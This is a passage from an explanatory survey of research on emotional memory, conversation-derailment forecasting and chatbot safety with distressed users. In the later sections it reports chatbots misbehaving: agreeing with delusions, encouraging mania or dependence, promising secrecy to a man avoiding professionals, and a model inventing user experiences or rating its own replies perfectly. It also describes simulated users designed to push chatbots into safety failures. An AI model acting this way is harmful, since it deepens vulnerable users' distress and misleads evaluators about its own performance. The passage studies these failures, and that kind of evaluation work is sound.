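| User modelling | Inferring traits, preferences and moods | 0.96 → 1.07 | 1.13 → 1.19 |

Search helped most with facts and contradictions, and much less with temporal reasoning and user modelling, the two abilities that matter most for explaining a feeling. This is probably because a search for the sister's engagement returns sessions about the sister and can miss the break-up, which involves other people and another time. Search improved abstention for Mistral but worsened it for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's history was limited to 16,000 tokens, and the longest histories run to 19,000, so search had a small advantage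 in some cases.

Models also held new support conversations with a user played by GPT-4o, which then rated their replies from 1 to 5. GPT-3.5-turbo scored 2.95 for long-term memory even with no history, because it invented plausible experiences for the user. When GPT-4o gave the support and had the full history, it rated its own replies 5.00 on every measure.

In Chen and colleagues' study, access to the full history raised the five models' average rating by 1.5 points for emotional support and 1.3 for personalisation. These ratings offer little support for the contrast the researchers draw, that personalised replies depend strongly on memory whereas emotional support can rely partly on general techniques.

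### Months of real conversation

People who write memory tests make sure that earlier messages matter. *RealCompanion* (Behnam, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often they matter in practice, using conversations between ten people and an AI companion. The conversations lasted 36 to 120 days and contain 27,218 messages, of which two people account for 73 per cent.

In a random sample of the users' messages, only 3.4 per cent depended on anything outside the current thread. For those that did, the furthest message required was a median of 2,157 messages back, about seven times the length of the friends' chat. The five most recent messages included a required one in only 2.2 per cent of these cases, and keyword search found one in 24.8 per cent.

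Models were poor at recognising when a message depended on earlier context. One detector, given the new message and the three before it, caught 6 of the 40 messages in the sample that needed earlier context and wrongly flagged 40 others. Models also used the same ten earlier messages 10 to 14 percentage points more often when the researchers labelled them "retrieved memories" instead of "earlier turns from this chat", even when nothing from the past was relevant. In emotional support, this could lead a model to bring up a break-up when the person only wants help with dinner.

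The 3.4 per cent figure probably understates how often the past matters for emotions, because the labelling procedure starts from what a message refers to. The message "My sister got engaged and I can't be happy for her" refers to nothing earlier, so the procedure could treat it as complete, even though the break-up explains it. Behnam and colleagues call the figure a lower bound, and they don't score empathy.

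The researchers also asked three agent systems, running Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, to read each person's history and describe how that person thinks, feels and decides. The systems recovered 86 to 89 per cent of the entries in a reference description, but only 56 to 59 per cent of what they wrote matched it. The researchers conclude that models infer more about people than those people reveal. However, a pipeline of models wrote the reference and people reviewed it, and the three systems agreed with each other more than with the reference. Some of the extra entries may therefore be correct but missing from the reference.

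### Who can say what a person felt?

Descriptions of someone's feelings are usually checked by asking other readers, but the person has information that no reader has. In Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues' *AttuneBench* (2026), 11 people in the United States held 200 conversations with chatbots, each at least five exchanges long, and then labelled their own emotions. They could label a turn with any of 20 words, such as "nervous" or "jittery", and an intensity. Eleven other models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, later read the conversations step by step and predicted the labels.

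The predictions matched the participants' labels poorly. F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1, were between 0.11 and 0.14 for exact matches, and between 0.23 and 0.28 with partial credit for words close in pleasantness and intensity. Labels were optional, so a model could also lose points for correctly identifying an emotion that the participant hadn't tagged.

Models did worst where noticing a change would matter most. Their average score with partial credit was 0.20 in conversations after which the participant's mood had worsened and 0.29 when it had improved. They also scored 0.20 for participants with a mental health diagnosis and 0.31 for those without. That comparison involves only five people with a diagnosis and six without, so differences in how individuals express themselves could account for much of the gap.

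A model's low score would mean less if people found the task just as hard. Lubrano and colleagues had three annotators predict the participants' judgements in seven of the conversations. When they had to pick which of two replies the participant preferred, they were right 50 to 72 per cent of the time, where guessing gives 50. The best models averaged 66.5 per cent on the same conversations. On yes-or-no questions about how the participant wanted the chatbot to behave, the annotators agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.38 to 0.51, where

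kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

For example, if two annotators each answer "yes" 70 per cent of the time, they will agree on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58 per cent of questions by chance. If they actually agree on 80 per cent, kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52. So annotators can agree fairly often and still have a kappa of about 0.5, because chance would produce most of that agreement. These figures concern preferences and don't show how well a stranger could name the emotions.

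Self-reports can be wrong too, since people may hide a feeling, misjudge it or describe an old one as if it were current. Emotion vectors inside a model would not settle what the writer feels either, because they don't simply measure the writer's mood.

The right source for an emotion label depends on how the label will be used. Suppose Ruth tells Ilya to try saying that to her face, and later explains that she was joking. Her report is the best evidence of what she felt, but readers who took the message as a threat are still right about how it came across, and Ilya has to respond to that. In a simulated conversation, whoever writes the script decides the emotion, so a high score shows that the model recovered the writer's intention. Real people's messages may express their emotions less clearly.

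### What a transcript leaves out

The friends type their messages, but if Ruth sent voice notes and the app transcribed them, "Fine, book it" would look the same whether she laughed or sighed. *VoiceLongMemEval* (Pahwa, Priye and Beedu, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an assistant that a restaurant was okay, in a flat voice that trails into a sigh. Weeks later, the user asks how they felt about it. An assistant working from the transcript would naturally answer that they found it okay.

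The benchmark has 316 questions about conversations that a language model wrote. Eight models answered them with 10,000 to 15,000 tokens of context, using either the plain transcript or the transcript with added descriptions of the voice. These descriptions, such as "quick and light, laughs mid-sentence", never name an emotion. They raised Claude Opus 4.8's accuracy from 14.5 to 56.1 per cent and Gemma 3-12B's from 6.6 to 19.5 per cent.

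These gains overstate how much information a transcript usually loses, because Pahwa and colleagues revised or discarded questions that another model could answer from the words alone. Adding random emotion labels also raised Opus's score, from 15.8 to 21.5 per cent in a single run, so some of the benefit may come from drawing the model's attention to emotion.

Another experiment tested whether Opus lacked the evidence or had it but didn't use it. The researchers told Opus to consider how things were said as well as what was said.

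| Questions | Transcript | Transcript, with the hint | Descriptions, with the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 202 that ask directly about feelings | 18.8% | 26.7% | 73.3% |
| 114 about actions, preferences or intentions | 16.9% | 55.7% | 63.1% |

On the indirect questions, the hint more than tripled Opus's score, even though the transcript contained no sound. The words already contained much of the evidence, but Opus had not used it without the hint. On the direct questions, the hint helped only a little, and most of the improvement came from the descriptions.

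*VoiceMem* (2026) also finds that the value of sound depends on the question. Memory systems that used only text were competitive at working out what an emotion was about, because people's choice of words conveyed most of that information. They did badly on questions about background sounds and other acoustic details.

Models can miss emotional changes even when they have the recording. *VoxMem* (2026) tested 15 audio models and found that they remembered what people said far better than how they said it. They followed a changing state reliably only when someone stated the change, so they could easily miss a voice that grows colder from week to week. In *Vox-Infinity* (2026), six of seven models answered questions about delivery better from an audio history than from text, but they did worse with audio on questions about precise wording, averaging 42.6 per cent compared with 71.3 per cent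 with text.

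## Forecasting that a conversation between people will turn hostile

At message 262 of the friends' chat, Ruth calls Ilya a control freak. Software can recognise the insult once she sends it, but a warning would be more useful earlier, perhaps at message 140, when she writes that, as usual, nobody asked her. *Derailment forecasting* means predicting, during a conversation, whether it will end in a personal attack. The model reads the conversation but doesn't take part in it.

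After each message *t*, the model estimates

p(t) = P(a personal attack will follow | messages 1 to *t*)

and raises an alarm if p(t) is above a threshold T. One alarm at any point counts as a prediction that the conversation will derail. If it ends calmly, the alarm was false.

Forecasting an attack is much harder than detecting one. Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2025), in *Forecasting Communication Derailments Through Conversation Generation*, trained the same small model, BART, for both tasks on discussions between Wikipedia editors. It was right 95.5 per cent of the time when it could read the whole conversation, including any attack. Without the last message, it was right 65.4 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Some of this gap will never close, because people can still change course after the forecast, as Ilya could by apologising after message 140.

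### Thirteen models on a debate forum

*Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?* (Tran, Gangavarapu and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 models on 19,578 conversations from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Half of the conversations end with a comment that moderators removed for being rude or hostile. The researchers paired each of these with a calm conversation of similar length under the same post, so that topic and length would not reveal the outcome. The models were not given the last comment of any conversation.

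These are five of the results. "False alarms" is the share of calm conversations in which the model raised at least one alarm, and "warning" is the average number of comments between a correct alarm and the attack.

| Model | Accuracy | Attacks forecast | False alarms | Warning | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT (from 2019) | 62.8% | 81.1% | 55.5% | 4.7 | +4.9 |
| RoBERTa-large | 68.6% | 73.4% | 36.1% | 4.2 | +1.6 |
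| Phi4 14B | 70.5% | 78.4% | 37.5% | 4.1 | +2.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 70.7% | 76.0% | 34.6% | 4.0 | +2.9 |
| Gemma2 9B | 71.0% | 76.1% | 34.2% | 3.9 | +1.8 |

The most accurate model was Gemma2, an open model with 9 billion parameters that the researchers had trained further on this task. It forecast about three quarters of the attacks, but it also wrongly predicted an attack in about a third of the conversations that stayed calm.

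Gemma2's accuracy fell only from 71.0 to 68.7 per cent when Tran and colleagues gave it just the latest comment at each step. So its forecasts depended mostly on how heated that comment sounded, and the earlier conversation added little. The forum also makes the task easier than it should be, because earlier comments in a derailed conversation may already be hostile. The model would then be partly detecting hostility rather than forecasting it.

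The training method may add to the problem. Nobody has labelled which messages lead toward an attack, so researchers train the models only on the state of each conversation just before its last comment. A conversation that nearly derailed and then recovered counts as calm, and the model isn't trained to judge that conversation at its tensest point. Tran and colleagues suspect that this leads models to overestimate the danger in tense moments. Consistent with this, 28 of the 30 best thresholds for the six strongest models were above 0.5. Tuning the threshold raised Gemma2's accuracy by 3.6 points.

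### Early alarms and withdrawn alarms

A warning of 3.9 comments is fairly long for these conversations, which average about six comments before the attack. A typical correct alarm comes around the third comment. A longer warning isn't always better. A model that raised an alarm after every opening comment would give the longest possible warning, but its alarms wouldn't show which conversations will turn hostile. CRAFT warned earliest, but it raised alarms in more than half of the calm conversations.

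The last column of the table measures whether a model changes its forecast when tension eases. It is

recovery = (false alarms withdrawn − correct alarms withdrawn) / all conversations,

where "withdrawn" means that the last forecast is back below the threshold. For Gemma2, this is 8.4 − 6.6 = 1.8 per cent. Since half of the conversations were calm, its false alarms occurred in 17.1 per cent of all conversations, and it withdrew about half of them. It also withdrew about one in six of its correct alarms just before the attack.

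Recovery shows more clearly than accuracy whether a model uses the earlier comments in a conversation. When Gemma2 saw only the latest comment, its recovery fell from +1.8 to −4.7, because one polite comment was enough to make it withdraw a justified alarm. But models that raise many false alarms can also score higher on recovery, since they have more to withdraw. This probably helps explain why CRAFT, the least accurate of the 13 models, has the highest recovery score.

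### When attacks are rare

In the test, half of the conversations derail, and about 69 per cent of Gemma2's alarms are right. Suppose instead that 2 per cent derail and that the model's other rates stay the same. Of 10,000 conversations, 200 derail and 9,800 stay calm:

correct alarms = 200 × 0.761 ≈ 152

false alarms = 9,800 × 0.342 ≈ 3,352

share of alarms that are right = 152 / (152 + 3,352) ≈ 4 per cent.

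A moderator would have to read about 23 flagged conversations to find one that derails. The result depends heavily on how common attacks are:

| Conversations that derail | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 2% | 4% |
| 10% | 20% |
| 25% | 43% |
| 50% | 69% |

Rates of toxicity vary widely across real online communities. According to *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), human labellers judged 1.8 per cent of posts in general communities about AI to be toxic, while the average in polarised ones was about 25 per cent. The share of conversations with at least one toxic post would be higher, because a conversation contains several posts, though not every toxic post is a personal attack.

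The assumption that the false alarm rate carries over to other conversations is just as important. ChangeMyView consists of arguments, and the calm conversations in the test come from posts that also produced an attack. A conversation between friends planning a weekend would probably trigger fewer false alarms. But if 2 per cent of conversations derail, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 34.2 to about 1.6 per cent for half of the alarms to be right, assuming the share of attacks forecast stayed the same.

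### When the conversation is long

A long conversation also gives a model more chances to be wrong. If each message in a calm chat carries an independent 0.5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in 300 messages is

1 − 0.995³⁰⁰ ≈ 78 per cent.

The assumption that errors are independent is doubtful, because successive forecasts are based on nearly the same text. A model that misreads message 150 will probably still misread it at message 151. If errors came in runs of ten messages, there would be 30 independent chances of an error, and the probability of at least one would be 1 − 0.995³⁰ ≈ 14 per cent.

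However, a false-alarm rate of 0.5 per cent per message is optimistic. Gemma2 raised false alarms in 34.2 per cent of calm conversations of around six messages. If the risk were the same and independent for each message, it would be about 6.7 per cent per message, and about half of calm conversations would have a false alarm by the tenth message.

One remedy is to average the forecasts so that a single spike counts for less. *Leveraging Speech Acts for Low-Data and Cross-Domain Conversation Derailment Forecasting* (Yuan, De Kock and Leckie, 2026) scores models this way, so a model does well only if it signals danger early and consistently. But in a chat of 300 messages, averaging all the forecasts would also hide a late change. If the forecast were 0.1 for 290 messages and 0.9 for the last ten, the average would be only 0.13. An average over only the recent messages would react faster, but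 a single spike would affect it more.

### Generating what might come next

A model can forecast hostility indirectly, by writing out how the conversation might continue. Zhang and colleagues had a version of Mistral 7B, trained on such conversations, write five continuations. A classifier judged whether each one contained an attack, and the majority result became the forecast. They had to train the model because ordinary chatbots seldom write offensive comments, due to their safety training.

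On the Wikipedia discussions, a Mistral classifier was 64.5 per cent accurate alone and 71.4 per cent accurate with continuations. GPT-4o, given four examples, scored 65.1 per cent and predicted an attack in 73.6 per cent of conversations, although only half contained one. On a set of four-message exchanges from ChangeMyView, the classifier alone scored 90.4 per cent and the best version scored 93.8 per cent. That set is unusually easy because its calm exchanges end with a reply that changed the original poster's mind.

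In these tests the model makes one forecast, just before the last message, but a moderator doesn't know which message will be the last. With only the first two messages of the Wikipedia discussions, the best accuracy was 56.4 per cent, and generating continuations of the discussions added less than a percentage point.

The gain also disappeared in a test where the model made a forecast after every message. In *Wait! There's a Way Out*, Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2026) averaged Gemma2's forecasts on ChangeMyView over ten generated next replies. Accuracy was 70.2 per cent, compared with 70.9 per cent without the replies.

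Generated replies may also be too friendly. *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (2025) reports that simulated group chats grew more positive as the number of participants rose above five. A forecaster that relies on such simulations could underestimate the risk of hostility in a large group.

### Waiting instead of raising the alarm

Kim and colleagues found a better use for generated replies by studying how people do the task. Nine student volunteers read ChangeMyView conversations one comment at a time, choosing after each whether to raise an alarm or see the next. In their second round, they raised false alarms in 15.6 per cent of calm conversations, compared with 36.2 per cent for Gemma2 on the same material. But they forecast only 55.6 per cent of the attacks, so their overall accuracy was similar to the model's.

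Gemma2's risk estimate averaged 0.61 when the volunteers raised an alarm and 0.72 when the model did, so the volunteers weren't simply waiting for more tension. The estimate then fell after 61 per cent of the model's alarms but only 24 per cent of the volunteers'. Kim and colleagues conclude that people sense when tension is about to ease. But part of this difference may be statistical, because the model raises an alarm when its own estimate is unusually high, and such estimates tend to be lower the next time even if nothing has changed.

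They then built a rule for waiting in the same way. When Gemma2's estimate passes the threshold, another model writes ten possible next replies, and Gemma2 estimates the risk after each one. If more than seven replies look calm, the system holds back the alarm until the next comment.

| Method | Accuracy | Attacks forecast | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2 alone | 70.9% | 76.1% | 34.3% |
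| Waiting when most replies look calm | 70.9% | 68.4% | 26.7% |
| Waiting at random | 69.4% | 69.0% | 30.2% |
| Higher threshold, chosen with the test answers | 70.0% | 66.8% | 26.7% |

The rule works better than waiting at random, so the generated replies carry information. But raising the threshold could achieve most of the same drop in false alarms. At the same false alarm rate, the rule forecasts only 1.6 percentage points more of the attacks than a higher threshold does. If 2 per cent of conversations derailed, about 5 per cent of the rule's alarms would be correct, compared with 4 per cent for Gemma2 alone.

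Two of Kim and colleagues' examples show that waiting can avoid a false alarm but can also miss a conversation that turns hostile. In the first, a commenter asks sharply whether people shouldn't be allowed to call a film star creepy. The system's estimate of hostility rises to 0.65, but nine of the ten predicted replies look calm, so it waits. The commenter later explains that it was a fair question, and the conversation stays civil. In the second, one commenter tells another that a crude remark adds nothing to the discussion. Nine of the ten predicted replies again look calm, so the system waits, but the actual reply is a sarcastic rewording of the remark. The estimate never passes the threshold again, and moderators later remove a comment for hostility.

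### Summarising how people talk to each other

On GitHub, where programmers discuss software, hostility tends to be less open than on Reddit. In *Toxicity Ahead*, Imran, Zita and colleagues (2025) examined 159 GitHub discussions that turned toxic after at least one warning sign. The first toxic comment came a median of three comments after the first sign. The gap was less than a day in 64 per cent of the discussions, but more than a week in a quarter of them.

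Among the comments where discussions began to go wrong, 43 per cent expressed bitter frustration, 23 per cent impatience and only 6 per cent an insult. These comments also used "you" more often than ordinary ones. Ruth's complaint that, as usual, nobody asked her fits this pattern, and a filter for offensive words would miss it.

The researchers first prompt a language model to write a *summary of conversation dynamics*, a short account of how the participants treat each other that leaves out the technical content. The summary should cover each person's intentions and ways of arguing, shifts in tone, and what set off the tension. The model then reads only this summary and estimates the probability that the discussion will turn toxic. For the friends' chat, the summary might read, "Ruth joked with Ilya at first, then answered him curtly, and now resents his decisions."

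With Qwen2.5-32B and a threshold of 0.3, the method forecast 86 per cent of the toxic discussions, and 94.5 per cent of its alarms were right (F1 0.90). Summaries in an earlier style gave an F1 of 0.75 with the same model and threshold. Removing the instruction to follow shifts in tone lowered F1 the most, from 0.90 to 0.83, which suggests that changes in tone help predict toxicity.

These figures are much better than those from ChangeMyView, but the task is easier. The model makes one forecast, right before the first toxic comment, and Imran and colleagues left out 34 discussions that turned toxic without warning. If those count as misses, the share of toxic discussions it forecast falls from 86 to 71 per cent. The result also depends heavily on the threshold, and at 0.5 the method caught only 48 per cent. On a separate set of 308 GitHub discussions, 65 of them toxic, the best F1 was 0.80.

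In 10 of the 22 toxic discussions that the method missed, the summary had left out or understated subtle signs such as frustration. In three, the toxic comment came long after the first sign. A summary can make a slow change easier to see, but only if the model that writes it recognises the early steps.

### Slow escalation, new places and newer models

*Can LLMs Be Efficient Predictors of Conversational Derailment?* (Olpadkar, Bajaj and Barrett, 2025) tested general chatbots with instructions and sometimes examples, but no extra training. On an earlier, smaller set of ChangeMyView conversations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet forecast 89.3 per cent of the attacks, 4.5 comments ahead. But its accuracy was only 64.7 per cent, which implies false alarms in about 60 per cent of the calm conversations.

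Although the models raised so many alarms, they missed what Olpadkar and colleagues call "slow-burn" derailments, which begin politely and worsen gradually. The researchers think the models give too much weight to early messages and too little to what builds up afterwards. The models also often mistook passionate but civil debate for hostility. Such a model might raise an alarm over a lively argument about cabins but miss Ruth's growing resentment.

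A forecaster trained on one community's conversations may also fail in another. Yuan and colleagues trained RoBERTa on different sources, tested it on ChangeMyView, and averaged the results over several training set sizes. On a scale where random guessing scores 50 out of 100, the model scored 65.1 after training on ChangeMyView itself, 49.1 after Wikipedia and 34.5 after GitHub. A second score, based only on whether the model ranks riskier conversations higher and not on the threshold for predicting hostility, fell less, from 66.7 to 61.1 with Wikipedia and 56.3 with GitHub. So a threshold that suits one site can be badly wrong for another, even when the model still ranks conversations somewhat better than chance.

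Training a model to recognise what each message does, such as complaining or criticising, helped it forecast hostility in communities it hadn't been trained on. For a model trained on Wikipedia conversations and tested on GitHub, this raised the ranking score from 41.2 to 54.2, where chance is 23.3. What a message does is less specific to a community than the words it uses.

None of these studies tested GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. In May 2026, Kim and colleagues still used Gemma2, a model from 2024, as the best available forecaster. *ConVAWG* (2026) tested a newer model, GPT-5.2, on synthetic dialogues about abusive relationships, but the task was to classify messages, for example as threats, accusations or surveillance, rather than forecast hostility. Small models trained on the data did much better than GPT-5.2, which was not trained on it. Adding the earlier dialogue improved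 the results only modestly, much as it did for Gemma2 on ChangeMyView.

There is also little evidence on conversations as long as the friends' chat. Some of the GitHub discussions in Yuan and colleagues' data run to about 120 comments, but the researchers kept only the last ten. With that limit, a model forecasting just before Ruth's insult at message 262 would read messages 252 to 261, without her early jokes, the complaint at 140 or the mockery at 232. *ConVAWG* comes closer to testing forecasts of a slow escalation. In its forecasting task, the model receives all the earlier conversations in a relationship and has to forecast the next one, about 24 times per relationship.

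## Responding to a user whose condition worsens during the conversation

Unlike a forecaster that only reads a chat between friends, a chatbot talking to a distressed person can change what that person believes and feels next with each reply. It therefore has to track its own replies too.

Suppose that after message 140, Ruth opens a private chat with the assistant and writes that the others planned the trip behind her back. The assistant answers that this must hurt and that she has every right to feel excluded. The reply is kind and probably harmless on its own. But Ruth may take it as a sign that she is right about the others, even though the assistant has only her account. If she then describes Ilya's next message in darker terms, the assistant may sympathise with an even more negative version of events.

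Small effects can add up. Say Ruth starts with odds of 1 to 9 that the others are deliberately pushing her out, and each sympathetic reply raises those odds by a fifth. After *n* replies they are

(1/9) × 1.2ⁿ.

One reply raises the probability from 10 to 12 per cent, and twenty raise it to 81 per cent. None of the replies contains new evidence, so Ruth has no good reason to change her mind. A judge who scored each reply separately might well pass all twenty.

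### Thirty simulated users

Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, call this pattern a *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loop*. Their test, SIM-VAIL, covers five psychological vulnerabilities. The replies in this table are invented.

| Vulnerability | A reply that sounds supportive | What it can reinforce over many turns |
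|---|---|---|
| Depression | It's fine to cancel and rest | Withdrawal from friends and treatment |
| Psychosis | Those coincidences do sound striking | The belief that someone is sending signals |
| Mania | Your energy is inspiring | Impulsive decisions and too little sleep |
| Obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) | I'm sure you locked the door | Repeated checking and requests for reassurance |
| Insecure attachment | I'm always here for you | Reliance on the chatbot instead of people |

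The researchers combined each vulnerability with six things a user might seek, such as agreement, closeness or permission to do something risky, to make 30 profiles. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the users and was told to plan messages likely to draw out a safety failure. It talked to each of nine chatbots three times per profile, for a total of 810 conversations. Each conversation had at most ten exchanges, with a median of eight. Sonnet 4.5 also scored each exchange, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored each whole conversation, both from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful).

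Scores were highest for users with psychosis or mania and lowest for users with OCD. Simulated users who sought the same six things but had no vulnerability received less concerning replies. Among the chatbots, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average (1.02), followed by GPT-5 (3.02), and Grok 4 had the highest. Newer versions generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for Grok.

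Because Sonnet 4.5 had played the user in its own test, the researchers tested it again with GPT-5 as both user and judge. Its average rose to 1.9, still below every other chatbot's original score, although those scores came from a different judge. All nine chatbots are now well behind the best models.

### How far the stopping rule explains the rise

Concerning behaviour increased as the conversations went on, most steeply with mania and psychosis. Weilnhammer and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to sort the conversations into four types:

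- *Low risk*: the score hardly rises.
- *Gradual escalation*: it climbs over several exchanges.
- *Early escalation*: it rises soon after the first exchange and stays high.
- *Recovery*: it rises and then falls.

The boundaries between the types are blurred. On a measure of how cleanly the groups separate, where 1 is the maximum, a four-group split scored 0.323 and a three-group split scored 0.305.

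The way conversations ended could also have produced some of the rise. The simulated user could stop as soon as it judged that the chatbot had failed, and for the clustering the researchers then repeated the last score up to the tenth exchange. Imagine a chatbot that has a constant 10 per cent chance of giving a bad reply, which scores 8, while all its other replies score 1. If every conversation stops at the first bad reply and the 8 carries forward, the share of conversations at 8 grows from 10 per cent after the first exchange to

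1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65 per cent

after the tenth. The average score climbs from 1.7 to 5.6, although the chatbot never gets worse.

To check for this, the researchers continued 766 of the conversations to the full ten exchanges. The average conversation score rose by only 0.23 points, and 83.5 per cent of the conversations kept their type. In the invented example, most would have dropped back to 1 after the bad reply, so the real chatbots' failures seem to have persisted. Stopping was also less closely tied to failure than the rule suggests. At most 44 of the 810 conversations ran to ten exchanges, so at least 46 of Sonnet 4.5's 90 must have ended early, but its average of 1.02 means that hardly any could have failed.

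The stopping rule therefore explains only a small part of the rise. The simulated user's persistence may explain much more, and the continuation doesn't rule this out because the same user kept pressing. The judge scored each exchange without seeing the earlier ones, so they could not have influenced its scores. But as a user's messages become more extreme, a chatbot's replies can get worse even if it would have answered each message the same way at any point in the conversation.

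### Changing a single message

Two further experiments covered about 500 conversations, starting in each from the first reply that scored 7 or more. In one, Weilnhammer and colleagues rewrote the user's preceding message more calmly and had the chatbot answer again. The new reply was much less concerning than a fresh answer to the original message. Similarly, Lu and colleagues found in their work on persona drift that the user's latest message largely predicted how far a model was from its usual role.

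In the other experiment, the researchers replaced the chatbot's concerning reply with a safer one and let the conversation continue. On a scale from 1 to 10, the next replies scored about 0.41 points lower than in an unchanged copy of the conversation. The difference did not clearly fade over five exchanges, so the effect of an early correction is small but lasts at least that long. The simulated user kept trying to make the chatbot fail after the correction, so a person who is open to a different view might respond better.

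### How well clinicians agree

These scores depend on what counts as a concerning reply. Weilnhammer and colleagues asked 27 doctors to rate 375 of the exchanges. Ratings from two doctors who read the same exchange had a correlation of 0.41, and ratings from a doctor and the judge model had a correlation of 0.49.

The second figure is easier to interpret with the first in mind. If each doctor's rating is a shared view plus independent error, even a judge that knew the shared view perfectly would correlate with a single doctor at only

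√0.41 ≈ 0.64.

The judge model reached about three quarters of that, so its scores are fairly informative when averaged over hundreds of conversations but not for a single exchange. Most of the doctors didn't state a speciality, and none of the ten who did was a psychiatrist. A psychiatrist who rated whole conversations agreed more closely with the judge model (0.73), but he was the study's lead author.

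Other clinicians had even more trouble rating replies one at a time. For *DistressBench*, a test from the company Scale AI, Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026) had three clinicians rate the safety of 492 chatbot replies. The clinicians' agreement was close to chance (a kappa of about 0.03), and the researchers withdrew the ratings. When the clinicians instead checked the last replies of the same conversations against specific written requirements, such as naming a crisis line, their kappa was 0.64. Identifying the turn where a conversation went wrong is much harder than checking whether a reply contains something it should.

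### A fixed script and a patient who adapts

The simulated users in SIM-VAIL adjusted their messages to the chatbot's replies. *The Slow Drift of Support* (Cheng, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters by comparing two kinds of pressure. In the fixed version, a simulated patient follows a planned path from everyday worries to demands that a chatbot should not meet, whatever the chatbot writes. In the adaptive version, a planner reads every reply and directs the next message at any sign that the chatbot is weakening. Three chatbots talked to the same 50 patients for up to 20 rounds of one message and one reply. GPT-5.2 played the patient and the planner, and also judged the replies.

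Each conversation ended at the first breach. Breaches include promising that nothing can go wrong, taking on the role of a therapist, and agreeing with a harmful belief.

| | Fixed pressure | Adaptive pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with a breach | 87.3% | 88% |
| Average round of the first breach | 9.21 | 4.64 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 9.14 | 3.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.77 | 6.25 |
| Grok 3 | 8.69 | 4.02 |

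Adaptive pressure hardly changed how many conversations ended in a breach, but it halved the time to the first breach. About half of all breaches were absolute reassurances, and few were direct medical advice.

In one case, a man who had recently stopped drinking and distrusted the healthcare system asked Gemini to hold him accountable every night and keep it between them. Gemini agreed to be strict, consistent and confidential. Together, these promises put a chatbot in the place of a sponsor or caseworker and support the man's wish to avoid professionals, even though each one sounds caring.

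The title suggests that the chatbots' limits wear down over time, which the averages alone don't establish. If the chance of a breach were the same in every round, call it *h*, then

1 − (1 − h)²⁰ = 0.873

gives h ≈ 9.8 per cent. Among conversations with a breach, the first would then come at round 7.3 on average. The observed 9.21 is somewhat later, so under fixed pressure the risk did grow. But the scripts begin gently, and in one the first six rounds only build rapport, so there was little to give way to early on. The chatbots may simply have failed when the difficult requests arrived.

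The breach rate may be overestimated. The same GPT-5.2 agent judged whether a breach had occurred and planned the next attempt, and the researchers manually reviewed conversations from only 20 of the patients. Because every conversation stopped at the first breach, the study could not test whether a chatbot would have recovered, as some did in SIM-VAIL.

### When the early signs look ordinary

These two studies use invented users. In *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) built 2,160 scenarios from 18 reported cases in which people came to serious harm after using a chatbot. The scenarios varied the user's age, gender and income. GPT-5 wrote each user's messages in advance, following clinical models of how a condition develops in stages. Four models replied to these messages in conversations of about 18 exchanges, and GPT-5-mini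 labelled each reply as improving the situation, worsening it or making no difference.

In one scenario, a young child tells the chatbot about her puppy. Soon she calls the chatbot her secret best friend because it remembered the puppy's name. Then she is late for ballet because she would rather practise with the chatbot, and in the last stage she panics when it doesn't answer. Recalling the puppy's name, which would earn full marks in a memory test, helps the child's dependence grow.

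These are the percentages of replies that worsened the situation:

| Model | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | Stage 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.8 | 12.7 | 10.2 | 6.9 | 7.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 41.2 | 37.3 | 30.8 | 25.5 | 34.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50.9 | 44.7 | 35.2 | 31.7 | 47.7 |
| Euryale 70B (a role-play model) | 54.9 | 60.1 | 60.9 | 60.5 | 86.5 |

All the models except Euryale did better from stage 1 to stage 4, as the crisis became more obvious. The stages do not all cover the same conditions, since the suicide scenarios end at stage 3 and only the homicide scenarios have a stage 5.

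This is the opposite of the rise in SIM-VAIL, probably because the users' messages differ. Here the messages become more explicit as the condition worsens, and they don't depend on the model's replies. In SIM-VAIL the user avoids openly forbidden requests and keeps trying to get the model to go along. A conversation can become easier for a model as it gets longer if the danger becomes clearer, or harder if the pressure grows.

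The stage 1 percentages also probably overstate what a model could have noticed, because GPT-5-mini read a description of each scenario that included the harmful outcome, which the tested models had not seen. A cheerful reply about a puppy may look harmful only to a reader who knows the outcome.

Still, a test by the company mpathic had a similar result. According to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026), clinicians designed 300 role plays of 10 to 15 turns for the test, and the models generally handled explicit suicide risk better than less clear cases.

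Newer models handle the clear cases much better. In August 2026, Transluce, a non-profit that studies AI behaviour, published results for 77 model variants in more than 50,000 simulated conversations of about 20 messages each. The newest models almost never endorsed suicide, and they reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2 to 36 per cent of conversations, compared with 69 to 82 per cent for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5.

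Many of the remaining failures occurred when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task, for example by helping to write a farewell note. When a user is in crisis, such a request may be the clearest sign of danger. TurnFlow found a similar pattern in conversations about everyday matters, where models often helped with the latest request and ignored what earlier messages implied about it.

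### Recognising distress without acting on it

A model can also recognise that a user is in danger and still fail to offer the help they need. Rein and colleagues tested 25 models for this on 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians wrote the user's messages. They also wrote a weighted list of requirements for each conversation, starting from a model's draft. The user writes once in 299 of the conversations and three times in nearly all the others. Three judge models checked only the last reply in each conversation.

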